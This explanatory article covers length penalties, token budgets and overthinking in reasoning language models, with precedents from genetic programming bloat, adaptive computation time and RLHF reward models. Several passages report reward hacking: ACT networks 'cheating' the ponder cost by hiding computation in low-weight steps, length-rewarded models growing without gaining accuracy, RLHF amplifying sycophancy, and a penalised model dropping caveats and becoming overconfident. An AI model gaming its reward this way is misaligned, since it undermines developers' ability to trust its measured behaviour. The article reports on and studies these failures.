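# Length penalties and token budgets for AI reasoning and output

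## Why reasoning and output grow, and what a penalty or a budget does

Length penalties and token budgets are two ways to control how much text a language model writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers count, limit and price its output in tokens. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token response costs five cents and a 20,000-token response costs a dollar. Longer responses also take longer to arrive and use more memory on the machines that run the model.

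Much of this text is reasoning. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its open reasoning model, describes the usual layout, in which the reasoning sits between a pair of "think" tags and the answer follows.

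### One prompt, four rollouts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a reward, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek rewarded its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, for correct answers and the right format, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself.

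The equation 8x + 9 = 23 will do as an example. An ordinary language model solves it in around 50 tokens, according to Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, while DeepSeek-R1 may use more than 1,000. Suppose a model in training produces four complete responses, or rollouts, to this prompt:

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 1.75 (right) | 1 | +1 |
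| B | 1,000 | 1.75 (right) | 1 | +1 |
| C | 100 | 4 (wrong) | 0 | −1 |
| D | 900 | 4 (wrong) | 0 | −1 |

The last column shows each rollout's advantage under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method that DeepSeek used. GRPO takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the rollouts for the same prompt (here 0.5) and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards (also 0.5). Training then makes the tokens of A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely. The calculation doesn't include length, so B gets the same advantage as A despite being five times as long.

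### Why responses get longer

Sometimes the extra text helps. As R1-Zero's responses steadily lengthened during training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and length both jumped. The returns diminish, though. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at each of its five effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, token use rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, while the model's score on the tester's index rose from 58 to 66.

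The reward may also favour length for its own sake. This length bias is an old problem with rewards that imitate human preferences. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studies it, and *λ-GRPO* (2025) summarises the finding: much of the gain in these rewards came from longer responses rather than better ones.

A subtler cause is the training loss, the quantity that each update reduces. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of a response, so rollout D's penalty of −1 is spread over 900 tokens and rollout C's over only 100. Each token of the longer failure is therefore penalized one ninth as much. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this may account for some of the growth that others had attributed to deeper reasoning. Useful reasoning and this averaging can both make responses longer, so a rising length curve alone is poor evidence of either.

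### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did more than any other study to define the problem, though it is now dated. It compared early reasoning models with conventional ones on the question in its title and found that the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on average, or about twenty times as many. One response, from QwQ-32B-Preview, contained 13 separate solutions in 901 tokens, although the first was complete and correct after 39. Later solutions counted objects, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic.

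The pattern held on real mathematics problems. In more than 92% of the cases where a model reached the right answer, its first solution already contained it, and that solution generally used less than 60% of the tokens. Easy problems led to more rounds of solution than hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 rounds on the two easiest levels of a standard test and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its total token count rose with difficulty. Some of this repetition is checking, which has a purpose because a first solution can be wrong. But Chen and colleagues found that later solutions increasingly repeated the strategies of earlier ones, which makes them weak checks.

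*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured this more directly. It took finished chains of thought from six open models, cut each one roughly every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. This gives a curve of accuracy against reasoning length for each chain. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the curve first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

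The 9-point loss is probably somewhat overstated, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to lie above the true peak. Most late steps changed nothing, and the amount of surplus text is a poor guide to the harm. On the MATH500 benchmark, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

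The share is lower under a different definition. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counted the tokens written after a model first reached the answer it would eventually give, right or wrong, and got 41–52% across five models. That count misses cases where a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that this happens in a non-trivial number of chains, and *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls it answer drift. Drift gives developers a reason other than cost to shorten reasoning. But a simple control acts on length, and length alone doesn't show which steps mattered. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step raised the probability of the correct answer and found that only about 4% of steps made a large difference.

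### A price per token

The simplest control is to subtract something from the reward for every token. Training with a length penalty aims to maximise

E[reward] − λ · E[length]

where E means the average over prompts and over the model's responses to them. The number λ (lambda) is the penalty coefficient, and it works as the price of a token in units of reward. At λ = 0.0002, for instance, 5,000 tokens cost as much as one correct answer earns.

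That penalty changes the rewards for the four rollouts above to 0.96 for A, 0.80 for B, −0.02 for C and −0.18 for D. The new advantages are +1.15, +0.83, −0.83 and −1.15. Training still reinforces both correct answers, but it now reinforces the short one more.

The trouble starts when one price has to serve problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model can handle an easy problem and a hard one in two ways each. The table gives the expected reward, less the price of the tokens, at three values of λ:

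| Approach | Tokens | Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00004 | λ = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem, brief reasoning | 300 | 96% | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.930 |
| Easy problem, long reasoning | 2,000 | 98% | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| Hard problem, full attempt | 12,000 | 60% | 0.600 | 0.120 | −0.600 |
| Hard problem, quick guess | 100 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

With no penalty, the long approach has the higher expected reward on both problems. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty works as intended on the easy problem, saving 1,700 tokens while lowering accuracy by two points. On the hard problem, the same penalty makes the expected reward for a full attempt lower than for a guess, so training pushes the model toward guessing. This would be true even if the full attempt were certain to succeed, because the penalty for 12,000 tokens is 1.2 and the reward for a correct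 answer is 1.

Feng and colleagues state that if a problem needs at least L tokens, a correct solution earns a positive total only when the coefficient is below 1/L. For the hard problem here, that limit is about 0.000083. The real limit is lower, about 0.000049, because the attempt succeeds only 60% of the time. Feng and colleagues argue that a coefficient low enough for the hardest problems puts little pressure on the easy ones, and *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) makes the same argument. In the table, lowering the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.00004 cuts the advantage of brief reasoning on the easy problem from 0.15 to about 0.05.

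With GRPO, a length penalty can put strong pressure on the model to shorten its answers to easy problems even when the penalty coefficient λ is small. If every rollout in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. Correct rollouts of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether λ is large or tiny. The same effect is harmful on hard problems. When every rollout is wrong and the penalty applies to wrong answers too, the shortest one gets the highest advantage at any λ above zero.

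Feng and colleagues saw something like the predicted collapse when they trained a model to be brief without the two safeguards in their method. They tested it on MATH500, whose problems range from Level 1 to Level 5, with Level 5 solutions needing the most steps. Accuracy was 0.96 on Level 1 and 0.07 on Level 5. The original model still scored 0.77 on Level 4. One safeguard varies the length penalty's coefficient with the share of a group's rollouts that are correct. The coefficient is 1 when all are correct, about 0.29 when half are, and zero when none are. The other safeguard protects the opening steps of the reasoning from compression. Because both were removed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of a uniform penalty.

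### From a price to a budget

A developer who sets λ finds out only afterwards how long the responses will be. A token budget turns this around. The developer chooses a limit B, and training aims to

maximise E[reward] subject to E[length] ≤ B.

A model that is optimal under the penalty formula at some penalty weight λ also solves the budget formula when the budget equals the model's average length, B. If another model earned more reward with an average length of B or less, it would also have scored better under the penalty. To find the λ that matches the budget the developer wants, training can raise λ when the average length exceeds that budget and lower it otherwise.

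*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. After each batch of responses, it adds η · (average length ÷ B − 1) to λ, where η is a small step size, and it keeps λ from falling below zero. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a step size of 0.01, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises λ by 0.005, and a batch that averages 1,600 lowers it by 0.002. (Here λ multiplies the excess as a fraction of B, so the penalty per excess token is λ/B.) If the model stays within the budget, λ gradually falls to zero and the penalty disappears. *LACONIC* also caps λ because, as the hard problem illustrates, a short wrong answer outscores a long correct one when the penalty per token is too high.

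This kind of budget limits the average, so individual responses may exceed it. Suppose the easy and the hard problem come up equally often and the budget is 6,150 tokens. The model can meet the budget exactly by spending 300 tokens on the easy problem and 12,000 on the hard one, as it would at λ = 0.00004. A hard cap of 6,150 tokens on each response would not reduce the needless 2,000 tokens on the easy problem, and it would cut off, or truncate, every full attempt at the hard one before it reached an answer. Liu and colleagues chose an average because olympiad problems typically need more tokens than simple arithmetic.

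Guan and colleagues used the budget formula, with accuracy as the reward, to compute the best possible results for three ways of ending reasoning early. The more flexible methods needed fewer tokens to match the accuracy of full reasoning. Choosing for each question whether to reason completely or not at all took 71.4% of the full token budget, setting a separate cap for each question took 35.0%, and setting a separate stopping point for each response took 14.2%. These are ideal results, computed with knowledge of how accurate the model would be at every stopping point, and the three published methods the researchers tested fell short of them.

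### Training, run time and reward hacking

These controls can apply during training or at run time. A penalty or budget in training changes the model so that it writes shorter responses without being told to. A run-time control limits or steers a particular response without changing the model. For example, OpenAI caps GPT-6 Astra's output at 128,000 tokens at run time and lets developers choose among five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max". Hard caps can also apply during training, as R1-Zero's limits of 32,768 and 65,536 tokens did. Those limits determined which attempts could finish and earn a reward.

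A length control used in training carries a risk that a cap imposed only at run time does not, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores best. This can lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to score its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Simple rewards for length are no safer. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to get more sophisticated reasoning from a small model that works with images by directly rewarding longer responses. The responses grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same.

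## Earlier penalties on growth: evolved programs and adaptive neural networks

Subtracting a price for length from a score is much older than language models. Statisticians have long chosen between models by minimising

error + λ · size

and a standard example is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the early 1970s:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

Here L is the likelihood, which is how probable the fitted model makes the data, and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest AIC is preferred. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so it has to raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the score. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks all of them toward zero. Lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those variables from the model.

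The weight of a penalty is hard to set. Akaike derived his from theory, as a correction for how much a model's fit to its own data overstates its fit to new data. Users of ridge and lasso usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out data. Researchers who evolved programs, and later those who trained neural networks to decide when to stop computing, had no such derivation and struggled to set the weight.

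### Programs that grow without getting better

Genetic programming searches for a computer program by imitating evolution. It starts with a population of small random programs, usually represented as trees. Each branching point is an operation such as addition, each leaf is a variable or a constant, and a program's size is its total number of branching points and leaves. A fitness function scores every program on the task, and fitter programs are more likely to become parents. Most offspring come from crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another.

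In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average size of evolved programs stayed about the same for some generations and then grew quickly, typically with no matching rise in fitness. They called this bloat. Small random programs often have to grow before they can solve anything, so bloat means only growth that brings no significant gain in fitness. Overthinking similarly differs from useful long reasoning in that the extra length doesn't significantly improve the answer.

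Several explanations rely on inactive code, which is code that doesn't affect a program's output, such as a branch multiplied by zero. A crossover that changes only inactive code leaves the working parts intact, so programs with a lot of inactive code tend to have offspring that perform as well as they do. The removal bias theory adds that inactive branches tend to be small, so the branches that replace them are bigger on average. Offspring that keep their parent's fitness therefore tend to be larger than the parent.

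Two other theories explain growth without inactive code. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued that, above a certain size, the spread of fitness is about the same for programs of every size. Since there are vastly more long programs than short ones, a search for programs of a given fitness will mostly find long ones. Stephen Dignum and Poli's crossover bias theory is based on the fact that crossover produces many tiny programs, some with only one node. Selection discards these because they almost never solve the task, so the survivors are larger than average, and the process repeats in the next generation.

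Šmid, Moravec and Ravber (2025) note in *MSP and NCFP* that researchers still have no consensus on why programs grow. But the usual kind of crossover removes as much code as it inserts, on average, so mean size can rise only if selection favours longer programs. A control that changes selection can therefore limit growth even if nobody knows why selection favours them.

### The depth limit and parsimony pressure

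John Koza, whose 1992 book established genetic programming, capped the depth of program trees, usually at 17 levels. If an offspring was too deep, his procedure put a copy of a parent into the next generation instead. Programs close to the limit had more offspring rejected, and each rejection added another copy of the parent, so the population filled up with programs just inside the limit. A depth limit produced bushy trees with most branches at full depth, while a limit on the number of nodes produced long, stringy ones. Giving oversized offspring a fitness of zero avoids the copying.

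The depth limit is still a common baseline. Šmid and colleagues tested it on a game in which an agent collects targets, and the best programs evolved under a strict limit of 6 levels were better than those evolved under limits of 10 or 25. Combining a loose limit of 25 with deleting nodes that had rarely run during the test produced the best programs overall and some of the smallest, although the average fitness of the population was lower. The experiment covered only one game, with 20 generations per run, but it's a reasonable hint that it helps to know which parts a program uses.

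Parsimony pressure is the version with a price. It replaces each program's fitness with

fitness − c · size

where c plays the part of λ. Most implementations kept c constant, and good values depended heavily on the problem and the other settings. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, worked out how to calculate it afresh in every generation.

The derivation is short. Suppose a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. The expected average size in the next generation is then the average of the current sizes, weighted by fitness, which gives

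expected change in average size = Cov(size, fitness) / average fitness

The covariance, Cov, is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter, and in that case the programs grow. To hold the average still, the penalised fitness must have zero covariance with size:

Cov(size, fitness − c · size) = 0

Cov(size, fitness) − c · Var(size) = 0

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

The second line follows because the covariance of size with itself is its variance, Var. For four programs with sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses 5, 6, 6 and 7, the covariance of size and fitness is 7.5 and the variance of size is 125, so c = 0.06.

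| Size | Fitness | Penalty at c = 0.06 | Penalised fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 7 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

Without the penalty, the expected average size would rise from 25 to 26.25 in one generation, but the penalty keeps it at exactly 25. To bring the average down to 20 in one generation, c would have to be 0.15. Poli and McPhee report that they tightly controlled average size in their experiments, even when they made the target rise and fall during a run.

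Like *LACONIC*, this method adjusts the penalty to meet a budget. The formula for c is also the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against size, so the penalty cancels the whole linear advantage of being large, including any part that exists because larger programs work better. If fitness starts to rise more steeply with size, c goes up. The method controls program size, but someone still has to know what size is right.

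Luke and Panait (2006) report in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* that combining a depth limit with a size penalty was generally more effective than using either alone. This makes sense because a limit doesn't favor a compact program over a needlessly large one when both are within it, and a penalty alone sets no firm maximum.

### When the penalty is too strong, or measures the wrong thing

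If c is too small, programs bloat anyway. If it is too large, evolution mostly minimises size and produces tiny programs that do nothing useful. In the example above, a fifth program with a single node and a fitness of 4 would score 3.94 at c = 0.06 and come last. At c = 0.2 it would score 3.8 and come first, because the other four would score 3, 2, 0 and −1.

Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, examined why the penalty so often worsened average results. They found that "failed" populations pulled the averages down and obscured others where the same kind of penalty had worked well. An average over runs can therefore look like a mild general loss when some runs have collapsed and the rest are fine.

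AIC penalises parameters to improve predictions on new data, but penalising a program's size may not have the same effect, because the number of nodes is a poor measure of how complicated a function is. In *Time Control or Size Control?*, Sambo, Azad and colleagues compare 4x + 8x + 2x + x + x with sin(x). The first expression is much longer, but it simplifies to the straight line 16x. A size penalty would favour the sine, which curves and could fit noise that a line would miss.

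Sambo and colleagues penalised the time a program takes to run instead of its size. Running time depends on a program's content as well as its size. In their measurements, programs of 75 nodes built from sines and cosines took as long as programs of 175 nodes built from additions and subtractions. They ran four existing bloat controls on five prediction problems, once controlling size and once controlling time. Controlling time gave more accurate programs in 17 of the 20 cases, on both the training data and the test data. Running time is hard to measure reliably, so the researchers had to stop background processes and fix the processor's speed.

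### A network that learns when to stop

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) is a closer precedent for reasoning models because its penalty applies to steps of computation. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and normally update their internal state once per item, however hard the item is. Adaptive computation time (ACT) lets the network make several updates before moving on, and the network learns how many to make.

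After each update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these numbers and stops when the total reaches 0.99. Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so the network stops after three updates. Its final output is a weighted average of the outputs at the three steps. The first two weights are the halting values, 0.2 and 0.5, and the third is the remaining 0.3 needed to make the weights add up to 1.

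Without some restraint, Graves expected a network to keep computing for as long as possible. He therefore added a ponder cost to the training loss:

total loss = prediction error + τ · (number of steps + remainder)

summed over the items in the sequence, with τ (tau) as the price. In the example the ponder cost is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. The remainder is there for a technical reason. Training adjusts a network by following small changes in the loss, but a count of steps only ever jumps by whole numbers. The remainder does change smoothly. Raising the first halting value from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the remainder to 0.2, and if it rises to 0.49, the total reaches 0.99 after two updates and the third disappears.

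When Graves penalised the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as a probability of stopping, the networks learned to "cheat". They set the first halting value just below the threshold, at 0.98 for instance, kept later values at zero for many steps, and then raised the value to stop. If such a network runs for ten steps, its expected number of steps is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The tenth step has a weight of just 0.02 in the weighted average of the outputs, but the networks made the numbers at that step so large that they dominated the average. This is a simple form of reward hacking, because the network uses ten steps of computation but is penalised for only about one.

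### What the ponder cost achieved

Graves trained 20 networks with the cost on total steps at each of many values of τ, on four artificial tasks and one task with real text. The clearest gain was on parity, where the network sees 64 numbers at once and has to decide whether the count of ones is odd. Networks without ACT got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT, the average error was below 5% at every τ of 0.03 or less.

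On a task that chained up to ten logical operations, the error fell from about 20% to almost nothing when τ was 0.01 or lower. ACT networks solved an addition task perfectly at every τ tested, and those that used the least computation took about one step per digit, as a person does on paper. On sorting, the best networks halved the error from about 12% to 6% but needed roughly nine times as much computation. Predicting the next character of Wikipedia text hardly improved. The networks used more steps at spaces, and more still at commas and full stops, but no extra steps on random ID numbers, which no amount of computation could predict.

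The parity results also show that a single time penalty can allow more computation for harder problems, depending on its value. At intermediate values of τ, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits to check. When τ was too high, the networks spent about the same time on every input, and their errors rose sharply with difficulty. When τ was very low, some networks showed a dramatic increase in steps beyond about 32 bits, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient method. He named sensitivity to τ as a weakness of the algorithm and wrote that it was not obvious how to choose a good value.

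### PonderNet: a preferred number of steps

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) dropped the penalty per step. Its network also produces a halting number after each step, but this number is the probability of stopping at that step, given that the network has not already stopped. If the probabilities at the first two steps are 0.3 and 0.5, the network stops after the first step 30% of the time and after the second 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5). The answer is the network's prediction at the step where it stops, with no averaging across steps.

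Training minimises

expected prediction error + β · KL(stopping distribution, prior)

The KL divergence measures how far the network's distribution of stopping times is from a prior chosen by the developer, and β sets the weight of that distance. The prior assumes the same chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is 0.2, for example, the prior gives a 20% probability of stopping after one step, 16% after two and 12.8% after three, with an average of five steps. The KL term penalizes stopping much earlier or much later than the prior, and encourages the network to keep trying different lengths.

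PonderNet's loss also closes the loophole that Graves found. ACT averages the outputs and then measures the error of that average, whereas PonderNet measures the error of each prediction and then averages the errors. A step that the network rarely reaches therefore has little effect on the loss, however large its outputs are.

On parity, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It solved the task at every prior tested except a stopping chance of 0.9, which implies barely more than one step. With a prior average of ten steps, it settled at about three, so the prior's influence was fairly weak (β was 0.01). Banino and colleagues then trained both models on vectors with up to 48 numbers to check and tested them on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet got almost all of these right and increased its computation to about five steps, while ACT did no better than chance. On a set of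 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet needed 1,658 steps to solve them all, compared with 10,161 for an ACT-based model. Its average error was also lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.29, but this difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to ACT. Banino and colleagues found that it solved parity at only a few values of τ between 0.0002 and 0.02, whereas Graves had reported average errors below 5% over that whole range. The two studies used different learning rates and different caps on the number of steps (20 and 100), so some of the instability may come from the training set-up. The ponder cost also remained in use after PonderNet. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) combines a version of it with networks that process images. PonderNet's more practical advantage is that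 its main setting is easier to interpret. A developer can guess that a task needs about five steps, but it is hard to tell what a τ of 0.005 means in practice.

### What carries over to language models

The covariance argument carries over best. If training made each rollout more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, responses would lengthen whenever longer rollouts tended to get higher rewards. For the four rollouts on the equation 8x + 9 = 23, the covariance of length and reward is 25 and the variance of length is 162,500, so a penalty coefficient of about 0.00015 would cancel this effect. The example's coefficient of 0.0002 is slightly higher, so it should shorten responses on average. This calculation is only approximate for real training, because GRPO's averaging over tokens adds its own length bias and an update for one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others.

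The older work also supports the worry that a fixed coefficient hurts hard problems most when it is set too high. The collapse that Feng and colleagues saw on MATH500 looks much like the results on the parity task at a high τ. Average accuracy could hide such a failure, as it did for evolved populations, so results need to be split by difficulty and by training run.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Language models don't reproduce by crossover, so theories of bloat that depend on it can't explain long chains of thought. Evolved programs crowded just below a depth limit largely because of Koza's rule of copying the parent, and training that truncates responses has no equivalent rule. The smallest programs in genetic programming are nearly always useless, whereas a pretrained language model can answer many questions correctly in a few tokens, so too strong a penalty might do little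 visible harm on easy questions.

The biggest difference is that a programmer can delete inactive code from an evolved program without changing its output, while cutting a sentence that seems redundant from a language model's text may change everything after it, because the model bases each new token on the earlier ones. People also read those tokens, sometimes to check how the model reached its answer, and a length penalty doesn't account for that use. Graves's networks produced no such text for people to read, since their extra steps only updated a list of numbers.

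## Long answers rewarded by preference models

A program can't check whether an explanation is helpful or a story is good. For open-ended tasks like these, developers usually take the reward from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, tends to make answers longer. Researchers have tried to stop this by changing the reward, the reward model and the tests that compare finished models.

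### From a mild preference to a strong push

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people chose. The network gives each answer a score R, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred, and if one scores 1 point higher, its probability is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The training data doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so the network can learn to base its scores on any feature that helps predict the winner, including length.

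In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues studied three sets of comparisons with a mild preference for length. The longer answer was preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs. But when they sampled eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Most pairs were too hard for the reward models, which gave both answers nearly the same score. In the easy pairs, where the models scored the preferred answer well above the other, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. When a model scored the wrong answer well above the right one, the wrong answer was nearly always longer.

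Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. It usually aims to maximise

E[R] − β · KL(trained model, starting model)

where the KL term, which PonderNet also used, keeps the trained model's answers close to those of the starting model. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers score 0.3 higher than short ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is only a 57% preference. At β = 0.1, however, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so 95% of answers become long. At β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the share is above 99.9%.

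Real training stops short of this solution but pushes in the same direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on models that flatter their users, derives a general version of the result: if a trait is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers, stronger optimisation makes it more common.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by current standards, on three datasets. WebGPT has questions with human preferences between long answers, Stack has technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

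To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. If training had only made answers longer, the rewards within a band would have stayed the same. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
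| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates show how often AI judges that imitate human annotators preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Stack's share in the third column may be higher partly because its starting answers were already close to the maximum length and couldn't grow much.

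Another comparison suggests that the judges were not simply favoring longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on the length-only reward did, yet those answers won only 48% and 52% of the time. The length-only reward also worked worse on these two datasets without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Still, a rise in win rate seems to be poor evidence that the reward model had learned much about quality.

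None of the fixes tested worked on all three datasets. Tripling β to 0.12 nearly halved answer length on WebGPT but made almost no difference on Stack or RLCD. A length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut the average answer to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred the answers from ordinary training 56% of the time.

Another experiment balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 53%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, so an imbalance between long and short winners could not have been the only cause of the correlation.

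### Taking length out of the reward

The most direct remedy again puts a price on each token, here called α:

R − α · length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the α needed to cancel the correlation depends on the covariance between reward and length, which keeps changing during training. Poli and McPhee handled the same problem in evolved programs by recalculating the coefficient every generation, whereas Chen, Zhu and colleagues tuned a constant α. The penalty improved their models' scores at a given length, but less than their own method did.

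Subtracting a length penalty from the reward may also replace long answers with another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Its answers got shorter and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. But it expressed more confidence in its answers and got fewer right on TriviaQA, where it had to write the answer itself. Training without the penalty neither raised its confidence nor lowered its TriviaQA score. One plausible explanation is that caveats use tokens, so the penalty discouraged the model from including them.

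Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or merely moved it, because the trained model will write different answers. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to tell which had happened.

ODIN separates length from quality inside the reward model. The network produces two scores, R_Q for quality and R_L for length, and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. Training also minimises

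|corr(R_Q, length)| − corr(R_L, length)

where corr is the correlation across a batch of answers. This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. Another term keeps the weights that produce the two scores at right angles to each other. Developers then discard R_L and train the language model on R_Q alone.

After the correction, the correlation between the quality score and length fell to −0.03, while the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance, when people had preferred the shorter answer, and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when they had preferred the longer one. Some length bias may remain within individual prompts, since the correlation combines answers to many prompts. The longer answers may also have often been better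 in ways the network could detect.

In one study, eight students preferred answers from models trained with ODIN to answers of about the same length from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The students were told to value brevity, but that instruction matters less here because the lengths were similar.

### Correcting the judge

An evaluation can miss a reward model's bias toward long answers if its judge shares that bias. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, asks an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its designers did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias in the data they had analysed. Developers could therefore rank higher on the leaderboard with models that wrote longer answers.

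Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns any number into a probability. The model term captures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term captures how hard each instruction is. The length term is

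φ · tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where the regression estimates φ for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. If the model term is −0.4, the length term +0.6 and the instruction term zero, for example, the predicted win rate is 55% before the correction and 40% after it.

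The correction was tested by telling models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The models were the same in both cases, so their scores on a good measure of quality shouldn't change much.

| Model | Win rate when brief, original → corrected | Win rate as normal, original → corrected | Win rate when verbose, original → corrected |
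| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

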